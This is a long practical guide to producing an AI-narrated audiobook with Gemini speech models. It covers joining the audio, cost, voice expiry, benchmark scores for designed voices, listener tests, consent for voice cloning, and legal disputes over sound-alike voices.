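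It may be better to record Margaret's narration one scene at a time, with a `<long pause>` wherever somebody else speaks. An editor can then cut the recording at the pauses and insert the other voices. With three scenes per chapter, this takes 43 requests instead of 81 and leaves fewer places where Margaret's voice could change abruptly. The producer should still try one scene first, because the narration may sound strange without the dialogue.

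Recording a whole chapter at once would reduce the number of requests further, but the voice would have longer to drift. Corrections would also be harder, because a new take to fix one mispronounced name would change the reading of the rest of the chapter. Scene breaks are natural places to divide the text because listeners expect a pause there, and a small change in the voice is less noticeable after a pause.

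The next job is to join the pieces. If a program simply puts one WAV file after another, each piece keeps its 44-byte header, and some players will stop at the end of the first piece. Others may play the later headers as sound, causing clicks about a thousandth of a second long. Requesting raw audio avoids both problems:

```python
import base64
import wave
from pathlib import Path
from google import genai

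client = genai.Client()
RATE = 24000
GAP = bytes(14400)  # 0.3 seconds of silence

cast = {"Margaret": "voice_...", "Danny": "voice_..."}
script = [
    ("Margaret", "", "I told him to go home."),
    ("Danny", "", "The last train has gone."),
]

def record(name, style, text):
    note = {"type": "speech_metadata", "style": style}
    line = {"type": "text", "text": text, "annotations": [note]}
    reply = client.interactions.create(
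        model="gemini-3.8-flash-tts",
        input=[{"type": "user_input", "content": [line]}],
        response_format={
            "type": "audio",
            "mime_type": "audio/l16",
            "sample_rate": RATE,
        },
        generation_config={"speech_config": [{"voice": cast[name]}]},
    )
    return base64.b64decode(reply.output_audio.data)

with wave.open("scene.wav", "wb") as scene:
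    scene.setnchannels(1)
    scene.setsampwidth(2)
    scene.setframerate(RATE)
    for number, (name, style, text) in enumerate(script):
        audio = record(name, style, text)
        Path(f"{number:04}_{name}.pcm").write_bytes(audio)
        scene.writeframes(audio + GAP)
```

The program saves every turn separately before adding it to the scene, so the producer can replace one line later without regenerating the others. The `wave` module writes a single header for the finished file. A fixed gap of 0.3 seconds is a starting point, since an interruption needs a shorter gap and an awkward silence needs a longer one.

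Raw audio has 24,000 samples a second at two bytes each, so an hour takes up:

24,000 × 2 × 3,600 = 172,800,000 bytes, or about 173 MB

The nine hours come to 1.56 GB, and keeping three takes of everything would need less than 5 GB. The charges for the audio, at the rates in Google Cloud's price list, are also small:

| Nine hours of audio | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2026 | $7.29 | $4.86 |
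| From 1 January 2027 | $14.58 | $9.72 |

Flash-Lite would save the publisher less than $5 even after the increase, which is hardly worth it for a long narration. It makes sense to use one model for the whole book, because Google doesn't promise that a designed voice sounds identical on both.

### Expired voices and replaced models

If Margaret's voice expires, the publisher can still use the chapters it has already downloaded, because they are ordinary audio files, but it can't record anything new in her voice, such as a correction, a trailer or the sequel. To keep the voices from expiring, a program could have each of the eight read the same test sentence every six months. At five seconds per voice, each round would cost about a penny for the whole cast, or two pennies from January. Comparing the recordings with those from the previous round would also show whether the voices had changed.

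A voice might change during a long production because Google sometimes replaces a model and automatically sends requests for the old one to its replacement. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model, on 13 August 2026. By 8 October, eight weeks later, requests for it were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google's release notes. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, will also be redirected to another model on 15 December, according to Releasebot.

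If Google did this with a speech model, the publisher's program would keep running, but Margaret might sound different in chapter 20 than in chapter 19. The release notes up to 3 December list no replacement for either 3.8 speech model. A future model also might not accept today's designed voices, and neither Gemini 4 Live nor the related translation model does. It is therefore safer to record the book in a few weeks than over a year, and to replay the test sentence before each session.

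A useful archive would contain:

- the raw audio of every turn, including good takes that the producer didn't use
- each voice's identifier, project, description and sample, plus any remixing instructions
- the script exactly as the program sent it, with its tags, styles and respelled names
- the name of the model and the date of each session
- a few minutes of each character speaking calmly, and shorter clips in other moods

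The description is the least useful of these as a backup, because sending it again would almost certainly produce a different woman's voice that also fits it. Some AI systems let users fix a "seed", a number that makes random choices repeatable, but Google's guide doesn't mention one for voice design.

The recordings are a better starting point because a voice-cloning system could imitate them. Google's cloning feature requires a recording of the speaker giving consent, and the guide doesn't explain whether a synthetic voice could meet that requirement. Another company's system might accept the recordings, if its rules and Google's terms allow it, but it would only approximate Margaret's voice.

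If Margaret's voice disappears partway through the book, it may be easier to design a new one and record all her narration again than to match the old one. The audio would cost less than $15, but the bigger burden is that somebody has to listen to the whole book again.

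## How to judge a designed voice

Before the publisher records nine hours of Margaret, somebody should check that her voice is good enough. There are four questions to ask:

- Does the voice match its description?
- Does it sound human?
- Does it stay the same from one recording to the next?
- Does it read the script correctly?

A voice can pass some of these tests and fail others. Margaret's voice might sound like a real woman's, stay the same throughout and get every word right, but have an Edinburgh accent instead of a Glasgow one. Most published rankings of speech models would miss that error because the listeners who vote in them never see a description of the speaker.

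### Matching the description

The main published evidence on how well Gemini's voices fit their descriptions is Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark. Google DeepMind gives these scores:

| System | Accents | Single voice qualities | Overall, English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 60.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 3.82 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 3.65 |
| Inworld Voice Design | 35.8 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 3.57 |

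Overall, the three systems are almost level, and Gemini's only clear lead is in accents. The multilingual scores seem to use a different scale, probably the 1-to-5 scale that Hume uses in other tests.

Searches in early December 2026 found no public description of the benchmark, so it is unclear how many voice descriptions it contains, whether people or software judged the voices, and how large the margins of error are.

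Some rough arithmetic helps to separate the gaps that probably matter from those that may be luck. Suppose the English scores are percentages, so that listeners accepted 71.4% of Gemini's voices as fitting their descriptions. If two systems have success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the gap between them becomes statistically significant at roughly this many independent judgments of each system:

*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

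It would take about 44,000 judgments of each system to distinguish Gemini's overall lead of 0.6 points over ElevenLabs from chance. ElevenLabs' 2-point lead on single voice qualities would take about 3,500, and Gemini's 15.4-point lead on accents only about 80. So the accent lead is probably real, while the overall lead could easily be chance.

The overall score also seems to give accents little weight. If it averaged only accents and single qualities, accents would need a weight of 23% for Gemini, 19% for ElevenLabs and 16% for Inworld. A fair test would use the same weights for every system, so the overall score must include something else, perhaps descriptions that combine several traits. For a publisher that needs a Glaswegian accent, the accent score is more useful than the overall one.

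Gemini's accent score was the highest, but if 60.8 is a percentage, about two in five of its accents were wrong. An average can also hide large differences between accents, so Gemini might be very good at a Texan accent and very bad at a Glaswegian one. Google DeepMind doesn't list the accents in the test.

### Hume AI's ties to Google

The company behind this benchmark is connected to the company that came first in it through Alan Cowen. He led a Google AI team working on affective computing, the study of software that recognises or expresses emotion. He left to found Hume in March 2021, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service.

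Cowen returned to Google in January 2026. He and around seven engineers joined Google DeepMind to improve Gemini's voice features, and Google bought a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume's technology, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Hume remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger. Eight months later, Cowen was one of the two people who announced Gemini 3.8 TTS for Google.

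None of this shows that Hume favoured Gemini. Hume sells its own voice-design feature, so Google is a competitor as well as a customer. Google's page also includes the one measure on which Gemini came last. In Hume's other large study, several companies ranked ahead of Google at keeping a voice consistent.

Google hasn't said whether it trained Gemini on ratings from Hume. In its post on Hugging Face, Hume offers to collect listeners' preferences for AI companies and help them use the results to improve their models. If Google used such ratings, it may have tuned Gemini to the tastes of the same kind of listeners who later judged it, and other listeners might like its voices less. The accent result would be much more convincing if a group with no connection to either company reproduced it.

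### Sounding human

Many more tests cover the general quality of a model's speech. The usual method is a blind comparison. Two models read the same sentence, and a listener who doesn't know which is which chooses the better reading or calls it a tie.

One such test is Voice Arena. *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (VoiceArena, 2026) explains its method and reports 44,387 votes on nine models in six languages. The older Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS came first, winning 86.9% of the comparisons that had a winner. But listeners called nearly 40% of all comparisons a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, Gemini's share falls to 73%.

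For the 3.8 models, Google DeepMind publishes Voice Arena ratings instead of win rates. Ratings like these usually follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win:

share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

In English, Flash-Lite is 26 points ahead of Flash TTS, with 1087 against 1061. If Voice Arena uses the standard scale, listeners would prefer Flash-Lite about 54% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The same formula gives these results for the other languages:

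| Language | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Expected share of wins for Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1232 | 1152 | 61% |
| Hindi | 1106 | 1076 | 54% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1204 | 1181 | 53% |
| Mexican Spanish | 1152 | 1146 | 51% |
| Vietnamese | 1135 | 1156 | 47% |
| English | 1061 | 1087 | 46% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1104 | 1134 | 46% |

Only the Japanese gap is large enough for many users to notice. Google DeepMind says both models hold "top positions" in English, but Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, rated 1068, ranks between them. The ratings have no margins of error, so the order of the three could be partly luck.

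Google's comparisons also became dated within a week, because Google DeepMind's tables compare Gemini with Eleven v3, and ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 on 28 September 2026. ElevenLabs reports in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind tests. That would be a gap of about 190 points on the standard Elo scale.

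Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, also ranks Eleven v4 first, with a rating of 1341 in its *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. Its listeners choose which of two readings of the same text sounds more natural, according to the firm's *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. In a summer ranking, before either company's new release, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was third with 1212, plus or minus 13 points.

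But another test found almost no difference between Eleven v4 and Gemini 3.8 in English. Askable Labs (2026) took 100 emotional passages from real interviews and compared 17 models' readings with one another and with the original recordings. In English, Eleven v4 scored 1,109.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS scored 1,107.1, after more than 15,000 comparisons across all the models and recordings. When the researchers allowed for differences between raters, the gap could have been anywhere from 24 points in Gemini's favour to 32 in Eleven v4's. Eleven v4 also came first in Spanish, where Gemini came second, and in French, where Gemini came fourth.

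The two results may differ because ElevenLabs chose its own scripts and competitors. A publisher choosing between Gemini and Eleven v4 for an English audiobook can reasonably treat them as equals on general quality and decide on other grounds, such as price. Eleven v4 cost 4.6 times as much per passage in the Askable study, though Gemini's price doubles in January.

Listeners' comments can be more useful than the ranking. Askable Labs counted complaints about the character of each voice, such as sounding robotic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS had the fewest of any model, at 2.9 per 100 appearances. Its weakness was timing, with 40 complaints about hesitations in 1,631 appearances, against 14 in 1,630 for Eleven v4. A French listener also objected to long, heavy stops at commas, so the producer should listen to Margaret read sentences with plenty of commas.

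The human recordings came ninth in this test, behind eight of the models. Listeners marked them down for background noise, muffled sound and stumbles. Preferring a voice is therefore different from believing it belongs to a real person, and the publisher should decide which it cares about. For an audiobook, preference probably matters more, because listeners already know they are hearing a performance.

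Preferences also depend on the particular voice. Many listeners found the voice of Cartesia's older Sonic 3.5 breathy or seductive. Some enjoyed it, while one compared it to a reading of a "raunchy novel". A different voice from the same model might have done better or worse. Margaret's voice is new, so a high ranking for Gemini is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy listening to her.

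### Staying the same

RW-Voice-EQ Bench, Hume's other large study, has a much clearer design than Hume's Voice Design Benchmark. Ayllon and colleagues wrote 496 prompts for 30 tests and had each system read each suitable prompt three times. At least three people wearing headphones rated each clip without knowing which company had made it, and each person heard at most ten clips per session. The researchers reported seven separate scores rather than one combined score.

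None of the study's seven scores measures how well a voice fits its description, so the study doesn't independently support Hume's voice-design scores, even though it includes voice-design tools from ElevenLabs and Inworld. The study tested only older Gemini models, using the Kore voice.

It is more helpful for assessing whether a voice stays the same. Raters judged whether two clips came from the same speaker when the delivery changed to a whisper, a shout or a different mood. Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 tied for first with a score of 3.53, and no Gemini model made the top five.

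The publisher can use the same method. A listener hears two clips from different chapters and says whether the same woman is speaking in both. Some pairs should contain two different women, because otherwise a listener who always said "yes" would get a perfect score. The voices that the producer rejected while designing Margaret are ideal for these pairs, because they also sound like hoarse Scottish women of about seventy-five. If listeners can tell Margaret from the rejected voices and still recognize her across chapters, her voice is stable enough.

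The producer can use speaker embeddings to choose which recordings to check, but they are sometimes wrong. Ayllon and colleagues tested embedding-based programs on 200 pairs of clips. In half the pairs, both clips came from the same speaker, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best specialised program, TitaNet, was right 89.5% of the time, against 69% for the best general-purpose AI model. If the publisher divides Margaret's narration into 90 scenes and checks each against her original sample, a program with TitaNet's error rate would get nine or ten of them wrong, which is too many for rejecting recordings automatically.

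### Reading correctly

A wrong word can ruin a reading that is otherwise excellent. Voice Arena's listeners could report faults in each clip, and VoiceArena calculated how often a clip won its comparison despite the fault:

| Fault | Clips that still won |
|---|---|
| None reported | 45.1% |
| Mild mispronunciation | 18.1% |
| Noise or distortion | 17.1% |
| Irregular pacing | 11.6% |
| Robotic voice | 10.5% |
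| Missing word | 10.2% |
| Extra words | 8.3% |
| Severe mispronunciation | 5.1% |

One clip can have several faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each. Still, listeners tolerated a slightly odd pronunciation much better than a change to the text. Askable Labs found the same pattern in its raters' comments. The raters excused mispronunciations in 45% of mentions, but counted wrong or missing words against the model in 78%.

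Numbers, codes and abbreviations caused trouble for every model in Voice Arena. A novel has fewer of these than a call centre, but it may have train times, dates, addresses and telephone numbers. A good test passage for Margaret would put several of them together with the book's hardest names:

> The 17:42 to Milngavie was late again. I rang 0141 496 0123 and asked for Dr Maguire of St Vincent St, who had known my mother since 3/4/1951.

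This tests two readings of "St", a date that British and American readers interpret differently, and a place name that few people from elsewhere can pronounce. A designed voice probably makes the same mistakes as the model's other voices, because the reading of "St" depends on the model. But it's safer to test the Margaret voice directly, since an unusual voice or accent can make correctly read words hard to understand.

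To check the whole book, the producer can transcribe the recordings with software and compare the transcript with the script, but the software will make its own mistakes. In Ayllon and colleagues' tests on difficult real-world recordings, the best transcription system got 6.72% of words wrong on average. At that rate, it would make more than 5,400 errors in an 81,000-word novel. Clean studio-quality speech should produce far fewer, but even a 1% error rate would mean 810 errors.

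The researchers also found that transcription software makes more errors with second-language accents, and more with excited or laughing speech than with angry or frightened speech. A cluster of mismatches in Margaret's happiest chapter may therefore be transcription errors rather than misreadings. The transcript can also look perfect when the reading was wrong. If Margaret pronounces "Milngavie" as it is spelled, the software may well print the right name, so somebody still needs to listen to the names.

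### Asking people who know the accent

Gemini's strongest result is in accents, but the score doesn't show who judged them. A panel of general English speakers would be a poor choice to judge Margaret's Glaswegian accent, because a listener in Ohio might accept any Scottish voice as Glaswegian. In RW-Voice-EQ, 46% of the raters lived in the United States and 36% in the United Kingdom, and only some of the British raters would have known Glasgow well.

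Some studies use native listeners for this reason. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, more than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons between seven speech systems in ten Indian languages. They also judged six qualities separately, including how easy the speech was to understand and how lively it sounded. In RW-Voice-EQ, native speakers judged whether a voice pronounced foreign phrases with a native accent.

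Margaret needs far fewer judges. Ten people who grew up in or near Glasgow would be plenty, and even two would catch the worst mistakes. Before mentioning Glasgow, the producer should play them a clip and ask, "Where do you think this woman grew up?" People who expect a particular accent are more likely to hear it.

Their answers are easier to interpret if they also hear two real women of a similar age, one from Glasgow and one from Edinburgh. If seven of the ten place the real Glaswegian correctly, seven is a realistic target for Margaret, and six would be very good. If all ten place the real Glaswegian correctly but only two place Margaret in Glasgow, her accent is wrong, however convincing it sounds to the producer in London.

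Listeners can identify a Glasgow accent even when an impressionist is doing it, so the producer should also ask them whether the woman sounds like somebody they might meet or like an actor putting on an accent. Local listeners can often name the word that made the accent sound fake. Respelling that word in the script may help if it is the only problem, but the producer needs a new voice if every vowel is wrong.

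People from different parts of a city may disagree about what sounds authentic, especially if they differ in age or social class. A retired headteacher and a retired shipyard worker could both come from Glasgow and sound very different. If the judges disagree by area, age or class, the description should probably say more about Margaret's background.

### Software that guesses a speaker's traits

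Classifiers that can label training recordings can also check a finished voice. Vox-Profile, a public benchmark for such classifiers, covers age, sex, accent and voice quality, as well as changing features such as emotion. It draws on more than 15 public collections of English speech.

These programs are most useful for sorting. If the producer has created 50 candidate voices for a cast of characters, a classifier could pick out the ones that sound oldest or most Scottish for the producer to listen to first. It could also show whether a revised description has made the voices sound older on average, which is difficult to judge by ear when every voice differs in several ways.

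Classifiers are less suitable for deciding whether Margaret sounds right. A classifier can choose only from the labels it learned, which may not include "Glaswegian". Researchers also categorize ages and accents differently, so two classifiers can disagree without either being wrong. Most training recordings are of real people, so a classifier may be less accurate on synthetic voices. The publisher would need a different tool for Margaret's French translation.

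A classifier whose labels were used to train a speech model will miss the errors the model learned from those labels. For example, if the classifier labels every hoarse voice "elderly", it would give a hoarse voice meant to sound elderly an excellent score for age, even if human listeners heard a forty-year-old with a cold.

A general-purpose AI model can rate whether a clip matches its description, but its ratings may differ from a human's. On expressive speech, Ayllon and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.47 between such models and human raters, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation fell to about 0.25 when they excluded tests in which the text or instructions revealed the answer. A model may therefore rate Margaret's voice as old because she mentions her grandchildren. Anyone who uses one should give it a script without such clues, and should trust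 it more to check whether a word is correct than to judge whether a voice fits a character.

### A blind test with twenty listeners

A publisher can test a voice against its description in an afternoon. Each listener hears the voice, reads two descriptions, only one of which the producer used, and says which fits the voice better.

1. Record the voice reading about 15 seconds of neutral text, with the style field empty. The text shouldn't contain clues such as "my grandson" or "the Clyde".
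2. Copy the description and change one trait to make a decoy.
3. Find 20 people who haven't heard the voice or read its description.
4. Play each person the clip alone, then show them both descriptions and ask them to choose. Put the real description first for ten of them and second for the other ten.
5. Count the correct answers. Fifteen or more is a pass.

The order in the fourth step matters more than people may expect. In Askable Labs' study, the clip on the right won 53.9% of the votes that had a winner, even though the researchers placed the models at random. That equals an advantage of about 27 points on the usual Elo scale, slightly more than Flash-Lite's English lead over Flash TTS.

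The choice of decoy determines what the test measures. If the decoy describes Danny, everybody will choose correctly, and the producer will learn only that Margaret doesn't sound like a teenage Texan. These decoys are harder:

| Trait | Real description | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "about 75" | "about 55" |
| Texture | "slightly hoarse" | "clear and smooth" |
| Accent | "from Glasgow" | "from Edinburgh" |

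The pass mark is 15 because listeners who couldn't hear any difference would still be right about half the time. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways for 20 people to guess. The chance that at least 15 of them guess correctly is:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2%

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct answers. A pass mark of 14 would add another 38,760 ways and raise the chance to about 6%. The producer should set the mark before the test, since it's tempting to decide afterwards that 14 was good enough.

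A good voice can easily fail a test this small. If 90% of all listeners would choose the right description, the voice will almost certainly pass with 20 listeners. But if 75% would, it has only a 62% chance of passing. With 40 listeners and a pass mark of 27, that chance rises to 90%, while the chance of passing by luck stays at about 2%. A score of 13 or 14 out of 20 is therefore a reason to recruit more listeners for a new test rather than discard the voice.

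The 20 answers have to come from 20 different people. One colleague who hears Margaret 20 times will probably give the same answer each time, which counts as only one answer. For the same reason, listeners shouldn't discuss the clip before they choose.

A pass also means only that the real description fits better than the decoy. If Margaret sounds 68, listeners would probably still choose the real description over a decoy that says "about 55", even though she sounds younger than the producer intended. "About 65" would be a stricter decoy. Asking listeners to guess her age before they see either description is a more direct way to measure how old she sounds, though guesses about older speakers tend to be too low.

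This test judges one voice, not the description or the service that produced it. To compare Gemini with ElevenLabs, a producer would need to use each service to create perhaps 20 voices from the same descriptions, then play every voice to a new listener. With only one voice from each, the better service might lose because it happened to produce an unusually poor one.

The wrong answers show what to fix. If most listeners choose "about 55", the producer can strengthen the wording about age in the description or try remixing the voice. If they split evenly between Glasgow and Edinburgh, they may not know the difference, so the producer should repeat that part of the test with Scottish listeners before changing the voice.

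## How designing a voice differs from copying a real person's

If no designed voice convinces the listeners from Glasgow, the publisher could hire a real woman from the city and copy her voice instead. Suppose it finds Moira, a retired bus driver of 74 with the right accent and a slight rasp. Copying her voice with Gemini takes four steps:

1. Moira records about 30 seconds of speech, which serves as the reference audio.
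2. She makes a second recording, in which she says that she agrees to the copying.
3. Google's software checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings.
4. If they match, the producer gets a voice that sounds like Moira and can read any script.

By default, Google stores the copy in the same way as a designed voice. A developer can instead ask Google not to store it, and receives a key beginning with `voicekey_` to send with each request. The key expires after seven days. Keys suit an app with thousands of customers who each want messages in their own voice, since a project can store only 200 voices. A nine-hour audiobook will probably take longer than a week to make, so storing Moira's voice would suit the publisher better.

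At launch, Constantin described voice replication as a feature of Flash TTS only. In its developer guide, Google lists it for both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite and recommends Flash-Lite for "reliable voice replication", so the cheaper model may be the better one for copying a voice.

### What the consent check can establish

Google hasn't explained how it compares the two recordings. The usual method is to compute a speaker embedding from each and accept the pair if their cosine similarity reaches some threshold *t*:

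cos(reference, consent) ≥ *t*

If *t* is too high, the software will reject Moira because she had a cold when she recorded her consent. If it is too low, her sister could record the consent in her place.

Someone with a recording of Moira's voice could pass even a perfect comparison by using another company's cloning software to fake her statement of consent. Google doesn't say whether it can detect a synthetic consent recording. Requiring speakers to read a fixed sentence does make it harder to piece together consent from old interviews. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, the guide to an earlier cloning service, gives such a sentence for each language, stating that the speaker owns the voice and agrees to Google's use of it.

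Speechify, another speech company, used to ask for much less: a form with the speaker's name and email address, which anybody could fill in. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, it stopped accepting the form on 23 September 2026, the day Google announced its models, and now uses a "consent challenge" to prove that the speaker agreed.

Willison quotes Google as offering to copy "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use", but it seems the speaker must also record a consent statement. An estate may therefore own the rights to a dead actor's voice and still be unable to copy it.

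A consent recording also doesn't settle what Moira agreed to. She may be happy to narrate this novel but not its sequels or an advert for payday loans, so she and the publisher need a contract that covers uses, payment and what happens to the voice afterwards. Since 2025, California has restricted clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses in reasonably specific terms and the performer wasn't represented by a lawyer or union.

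### The two methods compared

| | Voice design | Voice replication |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A written description | About 30 seconds of speech and a spoken consent |
| Target | Any speaker who fits the words | One particular person |
| Doing it again | Probably gives a different speaker | Should give the same speaker |
| Consent | No check | From the speaker, with a voice match |
| Storage | Stored voice | Stored voice or seven-day key |
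| Regional limits | None in Google's general guide beyond the API's own | Reportedly unavailable in several places |
| Provenance marks | SynthID | SynthID and C2PA |

The difference in the third row matters most to a publisher in practice. If Google deletes the copy of Moira's voice, the producer can submit her two recordings again and get a very similar one, but submitting Margaret's description again may not produce a similar voice. The publisher can also judge how accurate the copy is by playing it side by side with Moira's recordings.

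Designing a voice gives a publisher more freedom over who the speaker is than copying one does. The publisher can describe a hoarse 75-year-old woman from Glasgow without having to find one, negotiate with her or ask her permission to use the voice in a sequel.

### Where replication is unavailable

Replication is reportedly unavailable in Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and India. Google's general text-to-speech guide doesn't list any places where replication or design is unavailable. If the reported list is right, a publisher in London can't copy Moira's voice with Gemini but can still design Margaret's. It is unclear whether the restriction depends on the location of the developer, the speaker or the listeners.

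The guide doesn't give a reason for any restriction either. Google has left out two of these places before, when voice-controlled photo editing was missing in Texas and Illinois. PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos* (2025) reports that the company would say only that the feature wasn't available in all regions. Chirp 3 may be an alternative for some customers, since its server locations include the European Union and London. They should first check that they may clone voices there, because a server's location doesn't prove that local customers are allowed to.

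Voice design is still subject to the rules for the whole Gemini API. The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allowed developers to offer apps only in approved regions, and required the paid service for apps with users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If these rules still apply, developers can offer designed voices to users in those places if they use the paid service.

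Age limits may be a bigger obstacle than geographic ones. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, bars developers from using the API in apps that are aimed at, or likely to attract, people under 18. A museum whose dragon answers children's questions live would probably break this rule. Playing children a finished recording may be different, because the children aren't using an app that calls the API, but the museum should ask Google or a lawyer before relying on that.

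### Designed voices that sound like real people

No recording of Moira goes into Margaret's voice, but Margaret may still sound like somebody. Suppose that software for comparing voices wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. It would then match Margaret with about 80,000 of the world's eight billion people. Most of them will never hear the audiobook, so the more serious risk is a match with someone famous. Among 10,000 well-known voices, the chance of at least one match is:

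1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A publisher with 40 designed characters can expect about four matches. This estimate uses an invented error rate and assumes that real voices are spread evenly, which they aren't, but it shows why no company can promise that a designed voice won't resemble a real person's.

Unusual voices may carry a greater risk of closely resembling a real person's. In the earlier example, the training data held only five hours of speech from hoarse Glaswegians over seventy. Those hours might come from only a few women, and the model could reproduce one of them more closely than it would reproduce one of a million Californians. This is a guess, and Google has published no test of it.

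A user can also deliberately try to imitate a real person's voice, most obviously by putting their name in the description. A filter can catch names, but it would be less likely to catch "an elderly English naturalist who half-whispers in wonder at gorillas", which most British readers will recognise as David Attenborough.

The description doesn't need to hint at a real person, because the user can generate many voices and pick the one that sounds most like them. If one design in 100 could pass for a certain actress, a user who creates 200 voices has an 87% chance of getting at least one that could (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The user can then remix the closest one to make it sound more like her.

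Google's rules seem to mainly restrict what people do with a voice. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, lists bans on deceiving others and on using their biometrics without legally required consent. Google can make exceptions for artistic or educational work. The policy itself also forbids deceptively impersonating a person, living or dead, without explicit disclosure.

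The biometrics rule fits replication better than design, since a written description contains no body measurements. The impersonation rule covers both. Someone who uses a designed voice to phone a pensioner and pretend to be her grandson breaks it, but an openly labelled parody of a politician probably doesn't. There seems to be no public example of Google refusing a description because it was meant to imitate a real person's voice, or deleting a designed voice because it sounded like a real person's. That could mean the problem is rare, that Google handles it privately, or that Google doesn't check.

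OpenAI's written terms appear to go further. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that OpenAI has added rules for a feature called "Prompt-to-Voice", which require consent for voices and disclosure that the speech is AI-generated.

### Bette Midler and the sound-alike

Copyright gives little protection against sound-alike voices. US law protects a recording but expressly allows other people to make a new one that imitates its sounds. People who object to a sound-alike therefore usually rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity.

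The leading case, from the 1980s, involved a human imitator. Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer of Midler's, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler they had thought it was her.

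In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that this kind of imitation can be unlawful in California. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. The singer Tom Waits won a much larger sum in a similar case over a Doritos advert, which reached the same appeals court in 1992.

The Midler ruling is narrow and applies when someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The judges declined to say that every imitation in advertising is unlawful. They also found that California's statute on the use of voices didn't help Midler, because it covered a person's actual voice and the advert used Hedwig's. Her claim succeeded under common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

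Like Hedwig's voice, a designed voice contains no recording of the famous person. Under *Midler*, that isn't a defence if the user was trying to imitate her. But an accidental resemblance to a woman unknown outside Partick falls well outside the ruling.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, even if the sound is a simulation. English law has no general right of publicity, so a celebrity usually has to show that the public was misled, for example into thinking she had endorsed a product.

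### OpenAI's "Sky" voice

In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, including one called Sky. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. He contacted her agent again in May 2024, two days before OpenAI demonstrated a more expressive version of ChatGPT. On the day of the demonstration he posted one word, "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI system.

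Johansson said OpenAI's Sky voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. She hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI how it had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. *The Washington Post* found support for this in documents and interviews. The casting call hadn't asked for a Johansson sound-alike, and the actress said through her agent that nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

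NPR, the American public radio network, asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses. They found that Sky sounded like Johansson, but also like other actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen actresses who were as close or closer. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was.

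No court ruled on the dispute. A court would have had to decide whether an innocent casting process outweighs a chief executive's later attempts to get the famous voice and his public hint at the resemblance. If sounding like a star were enough to make a voice unlawful, the other actress couldn't earn a living with her natural voice.

### David Greene's case against Google

Google's NotebookLM, launched in 2023, can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. David Greene, who presented NPR's main morning news programme, *Morning Edition*, for years, believes that the male host copies his voice.

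Greene (2026) filed *Greene v. Google* in California on 23 January 2026, accusing Google of using recordings of his voice without permission to develop and train the product. His claims include unfair competition and violations of his statutory and common-law rights of publicity. He says the host reproduces his tone, cadence and vocal mannerisms, according to *Can an AI Company Imitate a Famous Voice Without Permission?* by the law firm Vondran Legal.

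Google calls David Greene's lawsuit "baseless", as reported in Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026), and says it paid a professional actor for the voice. Greene's side cites a forensic software analysis that, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, gave 53–60% confidence that his recordings were used in training. This is weak evidence if 50% means the result is inconclusive, but the software's scale may work differently.

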